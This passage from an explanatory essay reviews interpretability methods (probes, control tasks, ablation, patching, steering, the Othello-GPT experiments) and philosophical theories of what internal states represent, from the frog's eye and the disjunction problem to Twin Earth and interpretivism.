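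Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, test whether a probe is powerful enough to memorise. Suppose the real task is to predict each word's part of speech. In the control task, researchers give each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be 3 and "run" always 1, and train an identical probe to predict these labels. Because the labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can only learn them word by word. If it succeeds, the probe trained on the real task might also have memorised which words are nouns. As with sparse autoencoders, researchers can also compare the results with those from a copy of the network with random weights.

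Another remedy is to ask what a layer adds to something simpler. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures the information that a probe can use beyond a baseline. One probe gets the baseline $B$ together with the layer's activity $h$, another gets the baseline alone, and the quantity of interest is the difference in performance:

$$\text{gain} = \text{Perf}(B, h) - \text{Perf}(B)$$

If the baseline is the list of numbers that the model looks up for each word, a probe can use it to identify that "the" isn't a noun, but not to determine whether "waltzes" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence. If a probe trained on the layer classified words like "waltzes" more accurately than the baseline probe, that would show that the layer contains information the network computed from the context.

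These controls don't guarantee that the probe has found the intended property. Yetman describes work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using the activity of a LLaMA language model. The probes did well on the original kinds of statement, but their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions, in some cases to below chance. They had apparently found something that correlated with truth in the training statements but not in the negated ones. Yetman replies that the activity still carries information about truth, even if only indirectly. That satisfies his information condition, but it is a poor reason to call what the probes found a representation of truth.

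### Changing the activity

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an imaginary crow that calls out moves while you play Othello. The moves are nearly always legal. On the crow's perch, you find two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches the position on your board. The match alone doesn't establish that the crow bases its calls on the seeds, because it might lay them out for some other reason and never look at them again. You would have stronger evidence if you moved a seed and the next call fit the altered grid.

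Interventions on a network follow the same idea. Three kinds are common:

- **Ablation** removes a part of the activity, or the information in it. The simplest version sets some units to zero. A more selective version trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the part of the activity that the probe reads, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats this until linear probes no longer work.
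- **Patching** copies activity from one run of the network into another. An experimenter might run a model on "The man with the children" and "The men with the children", insert one layer's activity from the second run into the first, and see whether the model now prefers "are" to "is".
- **Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the activity while the model runs, for example to push it from "singular" towards "plural".

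Harding specifies what an ablation must do to count as evidence that the model uses a property. It must make the property less certain according to every successful probe that could plausibly resemble how the later layers read the activity. It must also leave other properties roughly unchanged, as checked by probes for them, because one pattern can carry several contents. If the ablation also scrambles information about the sentence's grammatical structure, worse output doesn't show that the model was using grammatical number.

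The output must also get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model given "the man with the children" assigns a probability of 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, both should end up near 50%. If the model instead assigns 99% to "was" and 1% to "were", the intervention has changed the verb's tense but has not removed the information that the subject is singular.

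To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter shifts the model's internal state towards the correct value. In the BERT example, this means changing the activity until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping other properties roughly the same. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, that supports the explanation that it had misrepresented the word as a verb.

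In practice, experiments only approximate these conditions. Nobody can train probes for every other property the activity might carry. Repeated linear ablation may leave information that a nonlinear probe can still read, and it may remove more than the target property. In patching, the second run might contain an error. If the model misrepresents "men" as singular in that run, copying its activity won't produce a plural. Harding therefore treats support for a representational claim as a matter of degree.

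### Othello-GPT

The best-known use of these methods is on a small network trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change many squares. A player needs to know the colours of the discs on the board to tell which moves are legal.

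Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello. It had eight layers, a residual stream of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. The researchers trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it a board, the rules, or information about which squares are adjacent. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

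A network could conceivably predict legal moves by memorising games. To test this, the researchers removed every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, withholding a quarter of the game tree. They then trained the model again on 20 million of the remaining games. The new model's predictions were legal 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.99% for the original. Yetman says the researchers tested it on the ordinary dataset, in which about a quarter of games would open with C5. Even if that is right and all the errors occurred in those games, their error rate would be only about 0.08%.

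The result is evidence against the view that the model is just a look-up table of memorised move sequences. However, the boards in the test may not all have been new to the model. Yetman writes that it had never seen many of the possible board configurations, but Li and colleagues note that different move orders can lead to the same board, so a board from a withheld game might have come up in training through a different sequence of moves.

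Next, the researchers looked for a representation of the board in the model's internal activity. They trained probes to read from that activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did poorly at this, but nonlinear probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of nonlinear probe had an error rate of about 26% on an untrained copy of the network.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probe computed the board itself. The comparison with the untrained network is some evidence against this, since a probe that could easily compute the board from any record of the moves should have done better on that network. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training might have put the moves into a form that was easier for the probe to use without the model computing the board.

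*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT encodes each square linearly as "mine", "yours" or "empty". This removed much of the worry that the probe was computing the board itself, because a linear probe has little capacity to work out which discs have changed colour over dozens of moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can read the board even in a single-layer version of Othello-GPT.

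None of this shows that the model uses the board, so Li and colleagues also edited it. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on E6, and the researchers want the model to treat it as black. They measure the probe's loss against the altered board $B'$ and repeatedly shift the activity $x$ in the direction that reduces this loss:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's reading and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. A single edit in a middle layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers also use information from before the edit and can partly undo it. The researchers therefore edited the activity for the latest move in one layer and in every layer after it.

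The researchers then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the model's top ten predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves that were missing. Over 1,000 test cases, the model averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the model could apply the rules to positions that could not have appeared in its training games.

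Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by steering, adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. Errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed the owner of a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. These scores are also a rough check that the edits were selective, because an edit that disturbed many other squares would have made the model predict wrong moves elsewhere on the board.

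Othello-GPT does well on Yetman's conditions. Its internal activity carries information about the board, linear probes can read that information, and editing the activity changes the model's moves to fit the altered board. The model also performs well on unfamiliar games. The edited model is evidence for Harding's misrepresentation criterion, because it represents the actual game's board incorrectly and its predictions fit that incorrect board.

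Harding's test would go further by using errors that the model makes on its own. Researchers could find an illegal prediction, check whether the probe shows a square in the wrong state, correct that square, and see whether the illegal move disappears. The main model makes too few errors to provide many such cases. A version that Li and colleagues trained on championship games would be a better subject because it predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

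The internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves could sometimes be read from an earlier layer than the complete board. This happened more often towards the end, when most empty squares may be legal moves anyway and simpler rules may be enough. Editing the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The model probably has more than one way to find legal moves and uses them side by side.

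### How interventions can mislead

An edit can produce activity that the network would never produce by itself. Later layers may then respond in ways that are poor evidence of how the network normally works, and this effect can grow with each layer after the edit. For example, Yetman describes an experiment in which researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its original value. The model brought up the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even identified itself as the bridge. Yetman thinks such features appear to meet all four of his conditions, but the experiment mainly shows what the feature can do at an extreme value. To find out what it does at ordinary values, researchers would also want to remove the feature while the model processes texts about the bridge and see what the model gets wrong.

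One safeguard is to compare the edit with edits of the same size in random directions. If those disrupt the model's behavior just as much, the effect isn't specific to the chosen direction.

An intervention can also make a state look less important than it is. Networks often have several routes to the same output, and when one fails, a backup may take over. Yetman compares this to a house that is struck by lightning during a grease fire, when either alone would have burned it down. He suggests rerunning the network and testing one cause at a time. But if removing either state alone changes nothing, it looks as if neither matters, and the experimenter has to remove both together to find out whether they do.

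Patching can even make a network appear to use a representation that it doesn't use, an illusion Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Suppose an activity pattern contains two numbers. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but no later layer uses it. The second is always 0, though a positive value would cause a later layer to make the output "cat". The network normally recognises cats without using either number.

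Now we patch along the diagonal direction, which combines the two numbers equally. The dog's pattern is (−1, 0) and the cat's is (1, 0). To give the dog the cat's value along the diagonal, we add (1, 1), which results in (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the output changes to "cat", which can make the diagonal look like the direction that represents the animal. Patching each number separately shows that this is an illusion. Patching only the first gives (1, 0), which has no effect because the output doesn't depend on that number. Patching only the second leaves it at 0. The diagonal patch works because the first number differs between cats and dogs, and moving along the diagonal to make up that difference also raises the second number, which controls the output but normally stays at 0. Checking whether any real input ever produces a pattern like (0, 1) also exposes the illusion.

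Causal abstraction is a method for testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers map parts of the network's activity onto the algorithm's variables. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and check whether both give the same output. If the outputs match in every case, the network seems to implement the algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that a sufficiently flexible mapping can fit almost any algorithm to any network.

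The reason is much the same as for powerful probes. Suppose the algorithm adds two numbers but the network never does. If the network's activity contains both numbers, a complex mapping can calculate their sum. It can also translate a changed sum into whatever activity produces the right output. The researcher then credits the network with an addition that the mapping performed. Linear mappings are much less able to add such calculations, but they only find variables that the network encodes linearly. An intervention is therefore more convincing when a simple mapping, fixed in advance, works on new inputs, as the Othello directions did.

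### Three cases compared

The table applies the tests to three kinds of state. The unused correlate is the number from the patching example that differs between cats and dogs but is not read by any later layer. The state without content is a unit that has the value 5 for every input and that later layers use as a constant. Since it never varies, its entropy is 0, and it can't carry information about the input. The representation is the state of one square in Othello-GPT.

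| Test | Unused correlate | Causally active state without content | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it carry information about the property? | Yes, a full bit if cats and dogs are equally common | No, 0 bits about any property | Yes, about who owns the disc or whether the square is empty |
| Could later layers read it? | Yes, with a single weighted sum, though they don't | They read the value, but learn nothing about the input from it | Yes, a linear probe can |
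| What happens if we remove it? | Nothing | Outputs get worse in general, with no link to a particular property | Predictions should get worse for moves that depend on the square |
| What happens if we set it to another value? | Nothing | General disruption | The model predicts the moves that are legal on the altered board |
| Can it be wrong, and would correcting it help? | It may differ from the true label, but correcting it changes nothing | No value would be correct or incorrect | Yes, after an edit it is wrong about the real game, and restoring it should bring back the legal moves |

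## What fixes the thing a pattern stands for

Othello-GPT's internal state for a square does well on the tests in the last section, but what it stands for is still open to dispute. Li and colleagues read it as standing for a disc on a board. One could also read it as standing for a property of the list of moves, because the model received only such lists, and a list of moves determines where every disc lies. Probes and interventions would give the same results on either reading.

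The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of what a state represents from the question of what makes it a representation at all. A theory of content has to explain why a state stands for one thing and not another, without assuming that somebody already understands the state the way a driver understands a map.

### What the frog's eye detects

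The standard test case is a frog. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve while they used magnets to move objects across its field of view. Each fibre in one group responded when a small dark object entered its part of the field of view, and kept responding if the object stopped there. A long straight edge had no effect, and neither did a colour photograph of flowers and grass, even when the experimenters waved it about. The fibre responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object over the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

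In a passage reposted as *A system for detecting an accessible bug*, the researchers admit they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers". The frog's behaviour only partly fits that name, because a frog will starve among insects that don't move and will leap at anything of insect size that moves like one.

Philosophers usually simplify the case to a single signal that makes the frog snap. The signal might stand for flies, for food, or for small dark moving things. These mostly occur together in a pond, so watching a healthy frog catch its dinner won't settle the matter. The choice does determine which snaps are mistakes:

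| If the signal stands for | A live fly | A dangled scrap of dark meat | A moving black pellet | An experimenter's hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | correct | mistake | mistake | mistake |
| frog food | correct | correct | mistake | mistake |
| a small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct | correct | mistake |

Lettvin and colleagues wrote that a bit of dangled meat "fools" the frog. That is only true on the first row.

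### Causes and the disjunction problem

The simplest rule, which Jerry Fodor called the "crude causal theory", is that a state stands for whatever causes it. *Covariance II*, a chapter by the philosopher Robert Cummins, raises two problems with this rule. For a symbol that stands for cats, the problems are that some things that aren't cats cause it and that some cats don't cause it.

The first problem, which Fodor called the disjunction problem after the logical term for an "or" statement, has had more attention. Suppose a small fox at dusk activates a network's cat pattern. We would like to call this a mistake, but the rule doesn't let us. The fox is now one of the pattern's causes, so the pattern stands for "cat or small fox" and was correct. Any other apparent error would also be added to what the pattern stands for, and so would not count as an error.

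Measuring information instead of causes doesn't help. The unit in the last section was active for 45 of 50 cat pictures and 5 of 50 others, so it carried 0.53 bits about whether a picture showed a cat. But it carried a full bit about whether a picture was one of the 50 that activated it. If a state stood for whatever it carried the most information about, this unit would stand for that mixed set of 45 cats and 5 other things, and it would never be wrong.

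Fred Dretske tried to make room for error by looking only at the period in which a system learns. In his terms, a state $R$ indicates a condition $C$ if $C$ obtains and, given suitable background conditions,

$$P(C \mid R) = 1$$

On his 1981 theory, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes it, $R$ represents whatever condition $C$ it indicates at the end of the learning period. If $R$ later occurs without $C$, it misrepresents. The theory works best for a system that learns a distinction perfectly and then encounters something new, but few networks learn so well that the probability of $C$ given $R$ is 1. And if the training pictures happened to include no foxes, a fox among them would still have activated the cat pattern, so it is hard to see why the accidental absence of foxes should decide what the pattern stands for.

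Fodor's own solution is to compare the causal links. A painted mule can make someone think "zebra" only because zebras cause that thought, whereas zebras would cause it even if painted mules didn't. The thought therefore stands for zebras. This handles lookalikes well but gives a surprising result for the frog. Flies set off the frog's signal only because they are small, dark and moving, so the signal seems to stand for small, dark, moving things, and a frog that swallows a pellet would have made no mistake.

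People disagree about whether anyone has solved the disjunction problem. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation with three philosophers linked to Rutgers University, who said it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had. The post's author thought this too pessimistic.

### What a state is for

A heart's function is to pump blood, even when disease prevents it from doing so. Teleological theories of content use this feature of biological functions to explain error. Most of them define an item's function as what earlier things of its type were selected for doing. A state can therefore have the function of tracking cats even when it fails to track them.

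In 1986 Dretske adopted a version of this, on which a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He recognised that it can be unclear what that function is. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with magnetic north, which leads them down into the low-oxygen sediment where they thrive. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, they have failed, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly. Evolution favoured both functions, since the bacteria reached low-oxygen sediment by following the magnetic field.

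The problem of distal content is how a state can stand for something distant when it also tracks the nearer causes in between. Dretske proposed that only creatures that can learn new ways to detect the same thing have states with determinate contents, since no fixed list of nearer causes would then cover every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems to rule out error in any perceptual system an animal is born with.

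Ruth Millikan's theory starts from how a state is used. One system produces a representation and another, the consumer, responds to it. The content is the condition that had to hold for the consumer to do its job in the way that led to its selection. Her best example is the honey bee, whose dance varies in length and direction with the distance and direction of nectar. The bees that follow the dance find food only if the two match. In the frog, the consumer is the machinery that aims the tongue. It helped frogs survive by bringing in food, so the signal stands for frog food. The signal needn't be reliable, as long as it was right often enough to be useful.

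Paul Pietroski devised a hard case for Millikan's theory. The kimu are imaginary colour-blind animals. A mutation gives some of them an inner state that responds to red, and they enjoy this state so much that they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers avoid them. On this theory, the state stands for the absence of snorf, and nothing in a kimu represents red. But if someone planted a red flag among the snorf, these kimu would walk over to it. Millikan accepts the result and replies that what causes a state needn't be what it represents.

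Karen Neander's theory gives the more natural answer. It holds that a perceptual state represents what the system was selected for responding to. A frog's eye can't respond to nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for doing so. It can respond to size, darkness and motion, and those make up the content. A second clause deals with distal content. The state represents the small dark moving objects rather than the light they reflect, because the frog's visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the objects, and not the other way round.

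Neander's theory suits the science of perception, which also treats surface features as coming first. It still allows for mistakes, such as when frogs with certain kinds of brain damage snap at hands and even their own limbs. It is harder to extend to thoughts about tomorrow, because tomorrow does not cause those thoughts. In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier contrasts it with a looser version in which a state needs only the function of varying with its object, whether or not the object causes it. The two versions assign different contents to some states.

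Nicholas Shea's theory may fit neural networks best, because it doesn't require a clean division between producer and consumer. It requires a system that brings about some outcome robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and conditions. Something must have stabilised that outcome, such as natural selection, learning, or its contribution to the system's survival. The system must also achieve the outcome through inner components whose relations to the world it can exploit, either because they carry information or because their structure matches something. Critics object that this admits too much, since even a plant that closes its flowers in response to both cold and darkness counts as minimally robust.

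Other philosophers have proposed different answers about what the frog represents. Nicholas Agar suggested "small, dark, moving frog food", and Manolo Martínez suggested something close to "fly", because being a fly explains why the other properties occur together. A few accept that there is no exact answer. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* argues against this last view, because researchers who disagree about whether a neuron represents prey or a black dot still assume that one of them is right.

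Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, thinks evolution doesn't help to fix what a pattern stands for. Catching flies helped frogs survive, but that doesn't show that selection was *for* catching flies rather than for catching what he calls "ambient black nuisances", even if every such nuisance is a fly. *Darwin and Disjunction* replies that a trait counts as the solution to a problem only under some descriptions. Biologists who study foraging rely on such descriptions to generalise. The reply is good but doesn't settle the question, because Millikan and Neander give conflicting descriptions of the frog, and biologists could use either.

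Their disagreement has a counterpart in interpretability. According to Chalmers, most theories of content rely on information (what causes a state) or on use (what the state causes). Researchers who collect the inputs that activate a unit are using the first kind of evidence, and those who amplify the unit and observe the output are using the second. Chalmers reports that philosophers increasingly combine the two. In the frog's case, the two support different contents, so an interpreter with both kinds of evidence may still have to choose between those contents.

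### Can training take the place of natural selection?

No network has evolved by natural selection, so teleological theories apply to networks only if training can also give a state a function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that it can. Weight settings that reduce the loss persist, much as helpful traits do. Mutations are random, whereas training shifts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. According to the paper, this difference is irrelevant because both processes establish a difference between working normally and working abnormally.

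Training also differs from natural selection in what it selects from. Natural selection works on variants that lived and competed, while training usually adjusts a single network and never runs most of the alternatives it passes over. How much this matters depends on how a function is defined. Neander's definition for bodily organs refers to genotypes and the fitness of ancestors, which no network has. But Millikan and Dretske both allow learning to create functions, and Justin Garson argues that a process can create them by keeping some things and discarding others, even if nothing makes copies of itself. Training would plausibly qualify on Garson's view.

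We would still need to know what training selected a state *for*. Neander gives the example of antelopes whose altered haemoglobin took up more oxygen, which let them live on higher ground, where better pasture improved their health. Selection favoured the whole chain. In Othello-GPT, the state for a square responds to the list of moves, matches the board, raises the probability of legal moves, and so reduces the loss. Millikan's rule would pick out the match with the board, because that match explains why the later layers succeeded. But the corresponding property of the move list was present in exactly the same cases, which raises the same problem as the black dots did for the frog.

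Relying on history to fix content also creates a problem when an exact copy lacks that history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a perfect physical copy of himself formed by a chance collision of particles. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did, but on standard teleological theories his brain states have no content because he has no history of selection. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of Othello-GPT, the resulting model would pass every probe and intervention that the trained model passes, but on these theories it would represent nothing.

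Defenders reply that our intuitions about such cases are unreliable. People could once imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but that didn't make it possible. Bence Nanay avoids the problem by defining functions in terms of what would contribute to an organism's fitness, without reference to history. An interpreter who keeps the historical definition should treat the training record as part of the evidence, because the weights alone wouldn't be enough to show what a pattern stands for.

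### Structure and inference

Structural theories place less weight on causes. They hold that a set of states represents a set of things when the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. Maps are the clearest example, since distances on paper mirror distances on the ground. Cummins defended a structural theory, and Shea counts structural correspondence as one of several relations that a system can exploit.

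Language models show this kind of structure without having seen anything. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, examples that matched names of reddish colours with numerical colour codes. The model could then give suitable codes for blues. To check that it hadn't memorised the codes, they also rotated the colour space, which changed every code but kept the relations between colours.

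The rotation also illustrates the weakness of structural theories, since many different things can share a structure. An idealised weekday circle has seven evenly spaced states. We can match these to the days in 14 ways that give neighbouring days neighbouring states, because Monday can go in any of seven places and the days can then run in either direction. The circle also has the same structure as seven people seated around a table. Something besides structure must determine that the states stand for days, and which state stands for which day.

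According to inferential-role theories, which Ned Block and others have defended, a state's content comes from its role in reasoning. A symbol means "and" if the system moves from "A and B" to A, from "A and B" to B, and from A and B taken separately to "A and B". No object in the world needs to cause the symbol. These theories work well for logic and for abstract ideas such as democracy, where a cause is hard to identify. They explain little about the frog's signal, which leads to a snap and hardly any inferences. Another problem is that if every inference counts, two people who disagree about whether cats can be trained have slightly different concepts of a cat.

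A language model can learn inferences from text alone, so these theories are among the most favourable to the idea that its states have content. It is a further question whether that content refers to anything outside language, such as actual cats.

### Interpreting the whole system

Interpretivists begin with the whole system instead of its parts. For them, a system believes and wants whatever the best overall interpretation attributes to it, where the best interpretation is roughly the one that makes the system's behaviour most reasonable. Davidson's interpreter sees only behaviour. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" belongs to the same tradition. It involves predicting what a system will do by working out what a rational agent in its position would believe and want.

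David Lewis gave the interpreter much more information. In a 1974 paper, he imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and nothing yet about his mind. Chalmers quotes Lewis's statement of the task: "Given *P*, the facts about Karl as a physical system, solve for the rest." Lewis didn't see interpreting a person this way as a practical project, but Chalmers thinks it is closer to practical for an AI system.

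Interpretivism works best for agents that act coherently, such as a person or a chess program. It is less helpful for deciding what a particular pattern in a particular layer stands for, because the interpretation applies primarily to the agent as a whole. Several interpretations may also fit an agent equally well, a problem discussed at the end of this section.

### Words or the world

A language model trained on text receives tokens and is trained to predict them, so the same question arises for nearly everything it might represent. Does the pattern that becomes active for "catapult" stand for catapults, or only for the word and the words that tend to appear around it? Linguists have long known that a word's context carries information about its meaning. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) links the lists of numbers that language models use for words to an older idea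 in linguistics, that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language can't connect its words to the world. They imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns so well that it can pass for one of them in small talk. Then one islander invents a catapult and writes about it. The octopus has never seen anything on land, and according to Bender and Koller it can't work out what the message is about.

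*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* answers that the connection to the world can be indirect. Cats cause people to write about cats, and their writing shapes the model, so a causal chain leads from cats to the model's states. Some theories don't require the object to be a cause. A barometer can represent a coming storm even though the storm doesn't cause the reading. Falling air pressure causes both. The paper adds that a capable enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, as physicists do about particles they can't see. The paper leaves open whether the octopus represents the catapult. The octopus carries information about the catapult, but the story doesn't specify whether the octopus has inner states with the right structure and effects.

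A long causal chain from cats to the model doesn't fix what the model's states stand for, however, because the chain passes through people's thoughts and words, which also cause those states. This is Dretske's bacteria problem with text in place of the magnetic field. Neander's second clause makes the problem worse, because it depends on which response is the means and which is the end. In predicting text, keeping track of the world seems to be the means, and producing the right word the end.

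Another reply is that language models inherit reference from us. Someone who has only heard the name of a distant town can still talk about it, because other people's use of the name connects the speaker to the town. Mandelkern and Linzen suggested in 2023 that a model's words can refer in this way if the model counts as part of our linguistic community. This may well be right about the model's output, but it doesn't automatically extend to the model's internal patterns. A person who reads French aloud without understanding it may utter meaningful sentences, but we wouldn't expect them to represent in their head what the sentences mean.

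Mollo and Millière, also in 2023, defended a more direct connection. Schüle argues that the later stages of training, which use people's ratings to adjust a model's answers, leave its core semantic abilities largely unchanged, and he cites Mollo and Millière as holding the opposite view. Teleological theories suggest a reason to favor their view. If raters check answers against the facts, their ratings depend partly on how things are, so training could select states for tracking the facts. But training selects for sounding plausible if that is what raters reward.

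In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a mortgage applicant called Lucie a score of 550. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The calculations inside the network don't explain this. With different training data, the same starting network might have ended up predicting people's political affiliation. Cappelen and Dever defend externalism, the view that content depends partly on facts outside the system, including its causal history. They think existing externalist theories are too tailored to human beings, and propose keeping the general idea without the details specific to humans.

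The SmartCredit example also shows how hard it is to tell whether a pattern stands for something in the world or for what people say about it. SmartCredit learned from old cases that human assessors had scored. Its output could stand for how likely Lucie is to repay a loan, or for what an assessor would have said about her. If prejudice led the assessors to misjudge people like Lucie, a network that gave her the same score would be wrong on the first reading but correct on the second.

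*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, sets out three options for a theory of representation in AI systems:

- **Use existing theories unchanged.** The abstract considers this unpromising. Current systems mostly lack direct causal links to the world, and it is unclear whether training counts as the right kind of selection.
- **Adjust existing theories.** This is plausible, but someone must show that links running entirely through people are enough, and that training selects for states of the world and not merely for people's representations of them. Otherwise a model's states would represent only how certain groups of people represent things.
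- **Build a new theory for AI systems.** The result might turn out to be the second option under another name. If it were truly different, methods from cognitive science might no longer apply.

The second option seems the best starting point, because its two requirements allow different answers for different states. Othello-GPT trained on randomly generated games, so its states can't just be copies of players' beliefs about the board. But a model's state for a rumour that appears only in gossip columns might represent only the gossip.

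### Images and tools

Many current models take images as well as text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes vision-language models that place a picture of a cat and the word "cat" in the same activity space, and argues that this makes the case against text-only models fragile, since the underlying design is the same. The conference abstract gives this less weight, because it counts photographs, like texts, as representations that people produced.

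Unlike a description, a photograph shows whatever was in front of the camera, regardless of what the photographer believed. A photograph of an identical twin resembles both twins equally, but it shows only the one who was photographed. If someone captions a photograph of a fox "cat", the picture still comes from a fox. Images therefore give a model a causal link to things in the world that doesn't depend on people's opinions, although people still choose what to photograph and often write the captions that the model learns from.

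Tools can also connect a model's outputs to the world. Suppose a language model reads a thermometer and switches a heater on and off. Its inputs and the effects of its actions now depend on the room. On a causal theory, that may be enough for one of the model's states to represent the room's temperature. Teleological theories require more, because they tie what a state represents to its function. If engineers connect the heater after training, the model's states keep whatever functions they had. But if training rewards the model when the room reaches the right temperature, a state that tracks the temperature could acquire the function of doing so.

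### Twin Earth and narrow content

Images and tools make content depend on the environment, and a 1975 thought experiment by Hilary Putnam suggests that it always does. Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different substance, XYZ. When a person on Earth says "water", they refer to H₂O, while their twin, who is the same in every relevant internal respect, refers to XYZ.

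The case is even clearer for a language model. Before the development of chemistry, people on both planets would have written the same sentences about rivers, rain and thirst. Two models trained in the same way on these texts would have identical weights. If reference depends on causal history, the "water" pattern stands for H₂O in one model and XYZ in the other. No probe or intervention could tell the two patterns apart, because every internal measurement would give the same result in both models. The patterns would also have the same structure and inferential role.

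Chalmers accepts that this makes interpretation harder. He suggests that an interpreter could include facts about the environment where they are available, or aim for narrow content, which depends only on a system's internal states and is therefore the same for both twins. He holds that mental states have both narrow content and "wide" content, which depends on the environment. An interpreter could describe the state as being about "the clear liquid around here" instead of water and lose little explanatory power.

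That reply is convincing for many practical purposes, since both models would give the same advice to a thirsty person, but it is less convincing if the dispute about text is still unresolved. The description "the clear liquid around here" picks something out only if the states for "clear" and "liquid" stand for properties of things and the state for "here" stands for a place. If those states stand only for words, the description only relates words to other words. Narrow content also won't satisfy most teleological theorists, who want to explain when a state is true or false of the actual world.

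### When several interpretations fit

W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "food", and the linguist can rule out either translation only by making assumptions about the rest of the language. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, another abstract for the same 2026 conference, applies this worry to Chalmers's proposed log of a system's attitudes. If an interpretation only has to make the system's behaviour rational, several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may do so equally well. The log would then depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand.

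A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an AI agent will pay up to 3 points for a concert ticket that is valid only if it rains, and up to 7 for one valid only if it stays dry. If the value of a ticket is its chance of being valid multiplied by what the concert would then be worth, one interpretation is that the agent gives rain a probability of 0.3 and values the concert at 10 points in any weather:

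$$0.3 \times 10 = 3, \qquad 0.7 \times 10 = 7$$

Another is that it gives rain a probability of 0.6 and values the concert at 5 points in the rain and 17.5 in the dry:

$$0.6 \times 5 = 3, \qquad 0.4 \times 17.5 = 7$$

Both descriptions fit the agent's offers exactly. In one, the agent expects a dry day, and in the other it expects rain and dislikes getting wet.

The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or justify stricter constraints on what counts as a good interpretation. Chalmers has a partial answer, because his interpreter can look inside the system as well as at its choices. If a state in the agent tracks the weather forecast, has the value 0.3, and changes the agent's offers in the expected way when researchers alter it, the first interpretation looks much better. But treating that state as the agent's probability of rain, rather than part of how much it values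 the concert, already assumes what the state stands for. The interpreter needs a theory of content to use the internal evidence, and the frog example shows that the leading theories can conflict even over a single signal.

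## How systems represent numbers

An ordinary computer represents numbers with a code that people chose. In a two-bit register, the bits 10 stand for two because the left bit counts twos and the right bit counts ones. The machine's arithmetic fits this code. If it adds 01 to 10, it gets 11, which stands for three.

The addition alone doesn't determine what the bits stand for. Under another common convention, called two's complement, a 1 in the left bit adds −2 instead of 2, so 10 stands for −2, 01 for 1 and 11 for −1. The same adding circuit works for both conventions. When it adds 10 and 01 to get 11, the result is correct both as 2 + 1 = 3 and as −2 + 1 = −1. The conventions differ when the machine compares numbers. It is using 10 as 2 if it treats 10 as larger than 01, and as −2 if it treats 10 as smaller.

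Developers do not specify how a language model encodes numbers internally, and before training, its vectors for the tokens "7" and "8" do not indicate that 7 and 8 are consecutive.

### Numbers on a helix

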